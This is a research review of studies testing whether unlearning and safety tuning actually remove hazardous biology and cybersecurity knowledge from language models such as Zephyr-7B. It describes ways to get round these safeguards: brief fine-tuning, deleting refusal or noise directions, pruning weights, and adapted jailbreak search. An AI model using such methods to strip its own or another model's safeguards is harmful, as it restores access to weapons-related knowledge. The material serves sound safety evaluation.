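Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 5 to 1,000 examples from one of three sources. The first was the forget set, which contains the hazardous material. The second was the retain set, which for biology consists of papers from across the field. Li and colleagues had excluded from it every paper in the forget set and any others that matched hazardous keywords. The third was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles even less related to the hazardous material. The RMU model was trained on plain text from these sources, and the other two models were trained on multiple-choice questions written from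 them.

The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP biology, where the original model scored 64.4%.

| | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Recovery share | 92% | 66% | 80% |
| After 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Recovery share | 94% | 51% | 81% |

Training on ten retain-set examples, which cover general biology, undid nearly all of RMU's effect and most of the effect of the other two methods. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully. MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points after training on the ten examples, so the attacker gets a model that still works. After training on the five forget-set examples, MMLU accuracy rose slightly in all three models, to 58.0% for RMU, 53.3% for NPO and 51.2% for DPO.

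Knowledge was easiest to recover from RMU, the method built specifically for hazardous knowledge, and hardest from NPO, with the safety-tuned DPO model in between. If unlearning removed knowledge and safety tuning only hid it, recovery should have been much harder from both RMU and NPO than from DPO. The order of RMU and DPO is not firm, though. When the team repeated the five-example test with the chat markers in place, the recovery shares were about 90% for RMU, 49% for NPO and 92% for DPO.

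NPO resisted best in both formats, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. They also note that their version of NPO damaged the model's general abilities more than RMU did. The NPO model still recovered fully after training on 1,000 retain-set examples, which suggests that much of the hazardous knowledge had remained in it too.

### Why ten examples cannot have taught the answers

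After fine-tuning, the RMU model answered about 400 more of the biology test's 1,273 questions correctly, a gain of 31.7 points. For the ten texts to have taught it those answers, each would have had to cover about forty questions on topics deliberately excluded from the retain set. Learning the test's format cannot explain the gain either, because the RMU model trained on ordinary prose, and a model that understands the format perfectly but knows no virology will still score about 25%.

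The format may have contributed to the recovery of NPO and DPO, since their ten examples were multiple-choice questions. These came from the same pool of harmless questions that the team had already used to make the two models, so they can hardly have contained much new information. But they could make the models more likely to pick the right letter again. That would restore 23 points to NPO and 29 to DPO only if the models could still tell which letter was right.

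"Unrelated" needs some qualification, because general biology is closely related to virology. Li and colleagues had switched to Wikipedia for their retain set because harmless biology texts interfered with unlearning. A thousand such texts might teach a model something useful for the test, so the full recovery at that size is weaker evidence than the partial recovery from ten. The Korean experiment controlled for this by giving the same lessons to a model that had never learned the language, but Łucki and colleagues had no equivalent model that had never learned hazardous biology. Some critics object that fine-tuning can re-teach what it appears to uncover, but that objection is strongest for long training on relevant text.

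Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning, like safety tuning, works through shallow features of the model, which would explain why so little training can undo it. In RMU's case, the feature is probably the noise, which also affects ordinary biology text and makes the next word harder to predict. Fine-tuning on biology papers trains the model to predict those words, and reducing the noise is probably one of the quickest ways to do so. The model can then use the knowledge in its later layers again without having to relearn any of it.

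Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University independently reached a similar conclusion. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, they reversed the effects of unlearning with small datasets that could be only loosely related to the unlearned material. They describe this as jogging the model's memory.

### The precedent in safety tuning

A year earlier, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) had found that harmless fine-tuning could undo a safeguard. That study looked at what happens to a model's refusals when customers adapt it for their own purposes. Peter Henderson co-wrote both studies. The models tested in 2023 were Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights are public, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's interface. Both models are now several generations old.

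Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories of prohibited use. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage that received a 5 before and after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| Ten examples of an obedient persona, none with harmful content (highest result) | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 72.1 |
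| Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly, another such dataset | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The last two rows are the closest precedent for the ETH Zurich result. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used collections of everyday requests and answers, and a customer who trained on them would not intend to weaken the model's refusals. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above its starting level.

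Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness, or the model may forget its safety tuning as it learns something new, as neural networks often do. The second explanation also applies to unlearning. An unlearned model acquired its hazardous knowledge during a long pretraining and the edit that hides it during a short fine-tuning. If further training erases the most recent and shallowest learning first, the model will lose the edit before it loses the knowledge.

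The rates in the two studies aren't comparable. Qi and colleagues counted harmful written replies after a full pass through a dataset, while Łucki and colleagues counted correct multiple-choice answers after a handful of examples. The gap between 16% in one and 92% in the other therefore isn't evidence that unlearning is the weaker safeguard. The DPO model in the ETH Zurich study is a better comparison because it was given the same test as the unlearned models.

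### How far the result reaches

The fine-tuning results all come from one model with seven billion weights, and the RMU results come from one published version of it. The team trained the NPO and DPO models itself after a limited search for good training settings, and someone with more time might have produced models more resistant to knowledge recovery. The figures for five forget-set examples are the best the team obtained, so they are suitable for judging whether any attack succeeds but overstate what a typical attempt would achieve. Because RMU was trained on prose and the other methods on questions, small differences between their recovery shares don't mean much.

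*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still compares its new unlearning method with RMU on Zephyr-7B and the even smaller Phi-1.5B. Results on models of this size do not show how quickly a much larger model would recover unlearned knowledge.

The evidence is also weaker outside biology. Zephyr originally scored only 42.6% on the cybersecurity questions, and after unlearning or safety tuning it scored 27.7% with RMU, 32.7% with NPO and 33.5% with DPO. Retraining on five forget-set examples raised these scores to 41.7%, 40.0% and 40.0%, which gives recovery shares of about 94%, 74% and 71%. The pattern resembles the one in biology, but DPO had lowered the score by only nine points, so each point regained adds eleven percentage points to its recovery share. Chance alone can move a score on 1,987 questions by about a point.

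## The ETH Zurich study: recovery without retraining

When a test trains a model, the training itself may have taught it the answers. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues) shows that some recovery tests do add substantial new information. Besides fine-tuning, Łucki and colleagues ran four tests that give the model nothing new to learn from. They deleted part of the model's activations, read the activations without changing them, set some weights to zero, and changed the prompt.

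If accuracy doubles under such a test, the answers must have come from the weights. The tester may add something from outside, such as a vector calculated with help from the original model, but the change is the same for every question, so it can't point to option A on one question and option C on the next. Failure is harder to interpret, because the tester may just have looked in the wrong place.

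The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP biology, with the recovery share in brackets. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Orthogonalization, one direction per layer | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) |
| Pruning | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |
| Adapted prompt search | 53.9 (70%) | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) |

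### Orthogonalization and the refusal direction

Orthogonalization comes from research on why chat models refuse requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual instructions, so the difference mainly reflects what distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They calculated this difference vector at many points in each model and kept the one that controlled refusal best.

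When they deleted this direction from the activations at every layer, the models largely stopped refusing. Qwen 7B complied with 79% of a standard set of harmful requests, up from 7%. Llama-2 7B went from 0% to 23% with its default system prompt, and reached 80% without it. Adding the direction made models refuse even harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous.

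Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction, even though one can be enough to switch it off. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them distinct, with the safety-related ones more alike than the rest. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes research from 2025 in which families of directions could control refusal, and in which a model still represented a request as harmful after a jailbreak had stopped it from refusing.

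Arditi and Chughtai, in *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow* (2024), had applied the technique to RMU with one direction per subject, the same at every layer. Łucki and colleagues gave each layer its own. They ran the original and the unlearned model on hazardous questions and, for each layer $l$, subtracted the average activations:

$$\mathbf{r}^{(l)} = \overline{\mathbf{h}}^{(l)}_{\text{unlearned}} - \overline{\mathbf{h}}^{(l)}_{\text{original}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{(l)} = \frac{\mathbf{r}^{(l)}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}^{(l)}\rVert}$$

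The bars over $\mathbf{h}$ mark averages, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{(l)}$ is the difference scaled to length 1. They then ran the unlearned model on WMDP and projected each layer's direction out of that layer's activations, with the formula Arditi and Chughtai used for their single direction.

### Whether part of RMU's effect is deep

With a direction per layer, the RMU model scored 64.7% on biology, slightly above the original model and up from 54.2% with a single direction. Its MMLU score stayed at 57.3%. In biology, this closes the gap that Arditi and Chughtai had attributed to a deeper part of RMU's effect. In cybersecurity, Łucki and colleagues raised accuracy from 27.7% to 41.6%, compared with 42.6% for the original model. This recovered about 93% of the lost accuracy, compared with 45% using the single direction.

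In a follow-up experiment, deleting directions at just the three layers that RMU edits recovered all of the biology accuracy. Deleting only the direction at the last of the three gave 56.7%, close to the single-direction result. This is probably because the edited layers add noise in somewhat different directions, so deleting one vector removes only some of it. Arditi and Chughtai suspected that RMU also repurposes useful neurons. If it does, the model evidently does not need them for this test, but multiple-choice accuracy does not establish that its written answers are as useful as before.

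Someone who downloads an unlearned model may not have the original, so Łucki and colleagues also estimated the directions from the unlearned model alone, by comparing its activations on hazardous questions and on harmless material. For RMU, this gave an accuracy of 52.5% or 54.6%, depending on the harmless material, or a recovery share of 66% or 72%. MMLU accuracy fell by three to five points. This is perhaps the cleanest evidence in the study that the knowledge had stayed in the weights, because the test used no model with intact knowledge.

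NPO and DPO resisted orthogonalization better, reaching 45.1% and 50.7%. (An appendix gives 56.1% for DPO in what looks like the same test.) Deleting a direction at any one layer brought them no higher than about 38%, so their effect is spread over many layers, whereas RMU's is concentrated in three. Orthogonalization also did more damage to these models, lowering the NPO biology model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%. The NPO cybersecurity model's MMLU score fell to chance, so the orthogonalization test can't show what knowledge that model retained.

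An informal replication, *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models*, used a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Deleting a direction recovered 57% of the lost biology accuracy for RMU and 64% for NPO, while deleting random directions produced no significant recovery. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so the 64% is hard to interpret. In the same project, deleting the refusal direction from a variant of RMU cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but did not raise WMDP accuracy. In that model at least, the direction that hides the knowledge is separate from the one that controls refusal.

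Orthogonalization does not work on every model. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) used it as a standard check on models trained to avoid toxic language. In GPT-2 Medium, it raised the average toxicity score of an RMU model from 0.363 to 0.525, about the level before unlearning. In Gemma-2B, it barely changed the score, from 0.356 to 0.357. Toxic language differs from factual knowledge, and both models are small, but the contrast suggests that the Zephyr result may not carry over to every model.

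### Reading answers from intermediate layers

The logit lens applies a model's final step, which turns the residual stream into next-token probabilities, to the activations after each intermediate layer. This gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. Łucki and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four answer letters at each layer and reported the most accurate layer. In the original Zephyr, the correct answers became readable at layer 19 of 32.

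This was the only test in which both unlearning methods resisted recovery better than safety tuning. Reading answers with the lens gave 48.2% accuracy for the DPO model, 38.6% for NPO and 31.8% for RMU. (The main text gives 56% for DPO, which does not match its table.) On many questions, the DPO model apparently reaches the right letter partway through its layers, then shifts away from it in later ones. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning removes knowledge from the residual stream more effectively than DPO does.

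However, the lens decodes the residual stream, not the weights, so a low reading can't distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that is temporarily unable to use it. The lens decoded almost nothing from the RMU model, yet that model recovered completely under orthogonalization. The linear probes have the same limitation.

The lens also has a technical weakness, because it decodes intermediate activations as if they represented information the same way the final ones do. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measure, Don't Optimize* that unlearning may change this representation and leave the knowledge intact. They used a lens that estimates how the remaining layers would transform the activations before decoding them. They applied it to 398 unlearned models that had learned facts about fictitious authors, and looked only at questions where the model's output did not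 reveal the answer. On their scale, 0 corresponds to a model that never saw the facts and 1 to the model before unlearning. The median RMU model scored 0.88 and the median NPO model 0.00.

So by this measure RMU retained more knowledge than the other method, even though the logit lens had detected the least in it. Facts added in a short fine-tuning may behave differently from knowledge acquired over a long pretraining, but other recent studies also find more knowledge in the intermediate layers than the ETH Zurich team did. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could still decode the target knowledge with 67% to 68% accuracy after several standard unlearning methods, compared with about 76% before unlearning and 25% by chance. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder at each layer, on WMDP among other benchmarks, and concluded that unlearning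 mostly makes the model's output step insensitive to information that its hidden layers still carry. Both approaches train a classifier or decoder on some of the answers, so a mild form of the objection to fine-tuning applies to them too. Testing on questions not used in training, as *Do LLMs Really Forget?* did, addresses much of that objection.

### Deleting weights

Pruning means setting selected weights to zero. Boyi Wei, one of the Princeton researchers, had earlier used a version of it with other colleagues to find the parts of a model responsible for safety behaviour. The method scores how much each weight matters for hazardous text and for general questions, then removes the weights that matter only for hazardous text. In the unlearned models, it selected 0.9% of the weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO.

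Deleting these small sets raised biology accuracy by at least ten points in every model, to 54.0%, 40.4% and 50.4%. MMLU accuracy changed by about two points at most. Many of the deleted weights must have been suppressing hazardous knowledge, because deleting weights that stored it should have lowered accuracy. Łucki and colleagues, however, describe the selection as finding neurons that store the knowledge. Zeroing a weight can't add a fact to a model, so this test is about as safe from the re-teaching objection as orthogonalization is.

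The cybersecurity results are more uneven. Pruning restored the RMU model to 41.8%, almost its original score, but raised the NPO and DPO models' scores by less than half a point. The method may have picked the wrong weights in those two models, or the effect of their training may not be confined to a small set of weights that can be deleted separately.

### Testing by someone who knows the defence

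The original evaluation of RMU included GCG, the standard automated search for jailbreaks, which failed. Łucki and colleagues adapted GCG to RMU and raised biology accuracy to 53.9% for RMU, 46.0% for NPO and 49.0% for DPO, without changing the weights or intervening on the activations. The original attack therefore failed because of limits in the standard search.

Researchers who worked on adversarial examples had met this problem before. An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A new defence often stops existing attacks because it disturbs something they rely on. Its developers run those attacks, see them fail, and report that the defence works. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. A later paper led by Florian Tramèr, who also co-wrote the ETH Zurich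 study, covered how to design such attacks. This work led to adaptive testing, in which the tester studies the defence, works out why the usual attack fails, and builds one that avoids the obstacle. Anyone who publishes a model's weights should expect attackers to do the same, since they can examine the defence for as long as they like.

An adapted attack can still give a misleading result when other researchers run it. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) ran the ETH Zurich team's adapted search on the same published RMU model and raised its biology accuracy only from 31.7% to 36.4%. On a different NPO model, they raised accuracy from 25.3% to 51.7%. They concluded that RMU was far more robust than the other methods they tried, the reverse of Łucki and colleagues' ranking. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*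 likewise rates RMU as robust after testing eight methods with prompts, output probabilities and probes.

Neither result outweighs the recoveries, because a search can fail due to how people run it, whereas the 53.9% and the 64.7% required knowledge that was in the model. But a developer who had seen only the tests by Diamant and colleagues might well have released the RMU model as safe.

Training a model against the test itself poses a related danger. Song and colleagues trained models to score low on their lens. This lowered the scores by hiding the knowledge from the lens, but fine-tuning then recovered more of it than before.

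### Whether black-box tests are enough

Łucki and colleagues conclude that black-box tests can't establish whether unlearning has worked. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Cooper Stickland, 2024) illustrates this by testing the same RMU model both by prompting and by fine-tuning. Rewording the questions and adding worked examples raised its biology accuracy from 14.6% to 29.3% at best. The starting score could fall below the 25% expected from guessing because unanswered questions counted as wrong. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary web text raised accuracy to 65.7%, against 66.3% for the original model.

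The study is better known for increases of up to 1,750% from prompting alone. That figure comes from a different unlearning method on cybersecurity questions, where accuracy rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below random guessing. The increase shows that the model had begun to answer more often, but it is weak evidence of how much the model knew.

Diamant and colleagues also found that the white-box search beat two black-box methods in most cases. One exception was a Zephyr model that had unlearned biology with a method called ELM, on which a black-box attack over several turns of conversation reached 54.1%, compared with 49.3% for the white-box search.

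Black-box tests are still useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because they directly measure what customers can extract with prompts. Even for such a company, they set only a lower limit on what an attacker could extract. Łucki and colleagues overstate the contrast a little when they write that their white-box methods recovered all the unlearned information, because without training the methods did so only for RMU.

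### How far unlearning resembles safety tuning

The study's boldest conclusion is that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training. Orthogonalization, pruning, changed prompts and a little unrelated fine-tuning all recovered hazardous knowledge from both the unlearned models and the safety-tuned one. Each recovered more from the model trained with RMU, the method designed to remove hazardous knowledge, than from the one trained with DPO.

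The comparison depends on an unusual example of safety tuning. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave WMDP questions to two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with and without the answer options. The models often refused the open-ended versions but almost never refused the multiple-choice ones. When given the options, they answered the questions they had previously refused about as accurately as the others. Deleting the refusal direction barely changed which letters they chose. The researchers conclude that the multiple-choice format measures knowledge and largely bypasses refusal.

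An ordinary safety-tuned model would therefore score close to its original accuracy on WMDP, leaving nothing for a recovery test to recover. The tests could recover accuracy from the DPO model only because its training had also targeted the correct options. The logit lens showed that the models also fail to answer in different ways. But the tests showed that all three kept much of the knowledge and that an attacker with the weights could extract it with few resources. For a decision about releasing weights, that similarity matters more than the difference in mechanism.

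### Whether NPO removes more

NPO had the lowest accuracy of the three methods after orthogonalization, pruning and the adapted prompt search, as it had after fine-tuning on five examples. Łucki and colleagues therefore suggest that gradient ascent may be a promising way to remove knowledge from weights. The result from Song and colleagues is consistent with this, since their median NPO model retained no more measurable trace of the facts than a model that had never seen them. But their NPO models varied considerably, and 26% retained significantly more trace than a model that had never seen the facts.

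However, NPO also damages knowledge that a model should keep. The ETH Zurich team's NPO model lost six points on MMLU, and the one that Diamant and colleagues tested lost 16. They also wrote 100 safe biology questions close to the hazardous subject, with help from a language model and without expert review. The NPO model scored 26% on these questions, about the same as guessing, while the original Zephyr scored 98% and the RMU model 47%.

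Damage of this kind can look like deep unlearning. The recovery share compares a model with the undamaged original, but an attack that uncovers hidden knowledge does not restore a general ability to reason about biology. This may be why NPO models fail to regain some of their accuracy. Separating damage from deep unlearning would require an NPO model that is as capable as the RMU model in everything else. Łucki and colleagues did not have such a model. They propose combining gradient ascent with methods that act on activations to get closer to one.

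## Testing whether facts are hidden or gone: retraining on some to recover others

In the ETH Zurich study, Łucki and colleagues used ten examples to revive most of what RMU had suppressed, but longer retraining on the same kinds of text might have taught the model some of the answers. A month after that study, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, October 2024) introduced a stricter definition of removal and a test that allows much more training without that risk.

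### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger define removal one question at a time. Take the year in which the World Health Organization (WHO) began, and suppose the only candidates are 1948, which is correct, and 1949. In a world where the answer was 1949, the training documents would give that year, and pretraining would produce slightly different weights. If an unlearning method removes the fact completely, the edited weights will not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. Chance still makes every training run come out differently, but the year has no influence on the result. In symbols,

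$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Here $Y$ is the answer to the question, $\theta$ is the model's weights after pretraining, and $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning. $I$ is mutual information, which Łucki and colleagues used to describe training texts. Deeb and Roger apply it to the weights.

If the two years are equally likely, the answer is one bit of information. If a method can always read the right year from the edited weights, the whole bit is still there. If the method is right 90% of the time, at least 0.53 bits remain, by Fano's inequality.

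This differs from the standard for deletion requests, which compares the edited model with one trained without the data. A model retrained without any document that gives the WHO's founding year might still infer it from a report on the fiftieth anniversary in 1998. That model would meet the deletion standard but fail this stricter one. The stricter standard makes more sense for hazardous knowledge, since an attacker doesn't care which document an answer came from. But the definition only works for questions that nobody could answer by general reasoning. No edit could be expected to stop a model from ruling out that the WHO was founded a million years ago, since anyone with a rough sense of history can do that.

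### Retraining on T, testing on V

The developer starts with a list of independent facts, meaning that someone who knew all but one of them and the rest of the training data still couldn't work out the remaining one. The developer randomly splits the list into a training set, T, and a validation set, V, and makes the model unlearn both. An attacker then fine-tunes the edited model on T, with the correct answers, and tests it on V.

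For example, the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980 and Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975. Learning the first date doesn't help anyone guess the second. If a model gives the wrong year for Juan Carlos after unlearning, but the right one after retraining on Pac-Man and hundreds of similar facts, the year must still have been in its weights. Retraining on T can help recover V because the same edit suppressed both sets, so weakening its effect on T may also weaken its effect on V.

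Deeb and Roger write the developer's aim as a contest with the attacker:

$$U^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{U}\ \max_{\text{Attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\left(\text{Attack}_T\left(U_{T\cup V}(\theta)\right)\right)\right]$$

The innermost term is the model after the developer unlearns T and V together. The attacker uses T to attack that model, and the score is the attacked model's accuracy on V, averaged over different splits. The best unlearning method, $U^*$, is the one that gives the lowest score under the strongest attack. Deeb and Roger tried only fine-tuning, so a low score in their experiments could mean that the facts are gone or that a better attack would have recovered them.

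This test fails if T gives away answers to V. Feng and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one part of a dataset can teach a model about another part that it has never seen. To check for this, researchers can train a model that never knew any of the facts on T and confirm that it still only guesses on V. Deeb and Roger could run this control only on facts they had invented, because their main model, Llama 3 8B, had already seen the real ones in pretraining. The highest accuracy they could get was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. Chance could explain much of that gap, since there were few questions and this was the best of several attempts. For the real facts, they had to rely on how they built the datasets to keep T from giving away answers to V.

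| Dataset | Facts | Separation of T from V |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the twentieth century and their dates | Random split |
| MMLU | Questions from academic and professional subjects | Different groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Random split after filtering |
| Random Birthdays | Random names with random birth years | Random split |

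WMDP needed the most work. Some of its questions are near-duplicates, and others test the same skill through a shared template, such as working out what a piece of code returns. Deeb and Roger filtered out both kinds aggressively, leaving 785 of about 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They then checked the most similar remaining pairs by hand.

### Facts from pretraining

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answer. Gradient difference negates the forget loss and adds an ordinary retain loss. Random incorrect answer fine-tunes the model on statements that replace the right answer with each wrong option. They rewrote the questions as plain sentences for unlearning but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, since a method should remove a fact in any format. Each dataset had five splits of 157 facts. Four splits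 (628 facts) served as T and one as V, and they ran each test with two different choices of V. They estimated that sampling error could move a score by about 5.5 points.

Unlearning was allowed to reduce the model's accuracy on the material it was meant to keep by no more than 5%. Within that limit, RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the forget set substantially, and random incorrect answer lowered it less. Retraining on T then brought accuracy on V close to its original level for every combination of method and real-world dataset, with a recovery rate of at least 88%. On MMLU, T and V came from different fields. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that could again answer business questions after training on subjects such as chemistry.

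Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods removed so little because they also had to protect other knowledge. They applied RMU more strongly to the Years data, until accuracy on the material to be kept had fallen to 25%. Retraining still brought back most of the dates, so an edit can badly damage a model's other knowledge without removing what it targets. They also ran the retraining test on the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had published and recovered most of the lost accuracy, which agrees with the ETH Zurich result.

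The 88% is not a recovery share. Deeb and Roger define

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

Suppose again that a model scores 65% before unlearning, 30% after it and 58% after retraining, and that the same retraining leaves the original model at 65%. The recovery share is 80%, but the recovery rate is 58/65, or 89%. A model that had lost everything and was guessing would still have a rate of 38%. The rate therefore makes unlearning look worse than the share does, and the 88% is not directly comparable with the 92% that Łucki and colleagues obtained from RMU. One advantage of the rate is that both models get the same retraining, so any benefit from practising the question format largely cancels out.

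Later papers have used the same test, but not always the same measure. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) subtracts accuracy before retraining from accuracy after it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, which uses the Years data as well as WMDP, points out that these differences are hard to compare when models start retraining at different accuracies. It therefore compares models with nearly the same accuracy after unlearning.

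Even a perfect result on this test would not prove that a model had lost its weapons-related knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that an edit could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so retraining on T might not recover the facts in V. The test also can't cover abilities such as writing code, because nobody can divide them into independent halves. The same is probably true of much laboratory skill.

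### Invented birthdays

The results differed on the fourth dataset, which consisted of random birthdays. Llama 3 8B couldn't have known these, so Deeb and Roger taught them to it by fine-tuning before unlearning them. Retraining still recovered most of the birthdays from the model unlearned with RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answer. If the model had known nearly all the birthdays before unlearning, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so retraining can have recovered very little.

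The first version of the paper reported the opposite. In its birthday data, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining seemed to recover the unlearned information. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found the mistake and reran the experiment. The results for the other three datasets did not change.

Another experiment makes it less likely that a low score only means the test is bad at finding birthdays. Deeb and Roger taught Llama a set of birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then ran unlearning on only the second half, which left the facts in place and forced the model to hide them. The model also had to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays, so it couldn't simply stop answering birthday questions. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays it was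 meant to forget and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining on T quickly raised the 35% to 83%. The test can therefore find hidden birthdays, at least when they are hidden in this rather artificial way.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so that an unlearning method can reverse it. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested two models that process images as well as text. They compared the models' knowledge of real faces and landmarks, learned in pretraining, with their knowledge of invented people and landmarks, taught by fine-tuning. Under NPO with identical settings, accuracy on the fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within one pass through the data, while accuracy on the pretrained knowledge fell much more slowly. This supports Deeb and Roger's explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the experiment measured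 how fast unlearning worked, not whether the knowledge could be recovered.

Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the difference. For a fact learned in fine-tuning, the model as it was before the fine-tuning is always a perfect solution. An unlearning method only has to restore that model, and no other knowledge is lost. Knowledge from pretraining has no such earlier model. They prove, under assumptions about how the two kinds of knowledge are connected, that reducing pretraining knowledge below a given level must also remove some of the model's other knowledge, and that the minimum loss rises with the amount of forgetting required.

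Benchmarks such as TOFU, which uses fictitious authors, fine-tune a model on invented facts and then test whether an unlearning method can remove them. This makes the experiment easy to control, but it may make the method look more effective than it is. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, notes that models often lose recently learned material during any further training, so some of the apparent unlearning on TOFU may be ordinary forgetting. Some of the best evidence for NPO has this problem, because both its inventors and Song and colleagues tested it on fictitious authors. Their results may be better evidence of how NPO affects fine-tuned facts than of how it would affect a model's knowledge of virology.

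However, the birthdays were both invented and learned during fine-tuning, and the experiment can't show which of these made them easy to remove. Random dates have no connection to anything else the model knows, which might matter as much as when it learned them. One way to separate the two is to put the chosen texts into pretraining. *Hubble* (2025) does this with pairs of models, one trained with the inserted texts and one without, so the second shows what complete forgetting would look like. The target for unlearning was to match the second model on the inserted texts and the first on everything else. None of the methods tested on the 8-billion-parameter version reached it.

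### Jogging a model's memory

Hu and colleagues released an early version of their study in June 2024, before either of the others. Their attacker has the unlearned model but not the original, and fine-tunes it on text related to the forgotten material that doesn't contain the answers. This is less strict than the T and V test because related text may contain hints. The results are convincing only to the extent that the experiments rule out such hints.

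The clearest test used strings of common first names. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorize strings containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned them until the model never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on text that always stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". After enough of this training, the model produced the full pair every time if the pair had originally occurred seven times per string, 23% of the time if it had occurred three times, and never if it had occurred once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left the association between them, so training the model to produce "Anthony" also made "Mark" more likely.

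Hu and colleagues found the same effect with TOFU's fictional authors. They had a small model, Phi-1.5, unlearn ten of them, retrained it on questions that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked it for the other titles. After light unlearning, it produced them in more than 70% of cases, though heavier unlearning made this harder. As a control, they gave the same training to a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never seen the authors, and it produced none of the titles. Facts learned in fine-tuning can evidently survive unlearning too, at least when they are connected, as an author's books are.

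In another test, Llama-2-7B-Chat memorized passages from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearned them. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on general facts about the main characters made it reproduce some of the passages word for word. Those facts could hardly have taught it the exact wording, and fine-tuning a model that had never memorized the passages on the same facts brought its output no closer to them.

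The WMDP results are the most relevant to safety and the least certain. Hu and colleagues took 15 questions, found public articles related to them, and had GPT-4 write background paragraphs on the things they mentioned. They then tested the models on 70 questions without answer options, and GPT-4 graded the written answers from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, each applied to a small set of added weights, lowered the average to 1.67, 1.09 and 1.00. Retraining raised all three scores to between 5.0 and 5.2.

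This text was written around the test material, and only GPT-4 checked that it did not reveal any answers. The experiment had no control model that lacked the knowledge, so some of the gain could be new learning. The grading was also a problem, because unlearned models often wrote gibberish and any readable text on the right subject would score better, even if it was wrong. One retrained model answered a cybersecurity question with a general essay on the subject and got 6 out of 10.

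Their RMU results show how much the form of the test matters.

| Zephyr-7B on WMDP | Multiple-choice accuracy | Written answers, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.8% | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 30.9% | 1.89 |
| After retraining | 48.1% | 2.24 |
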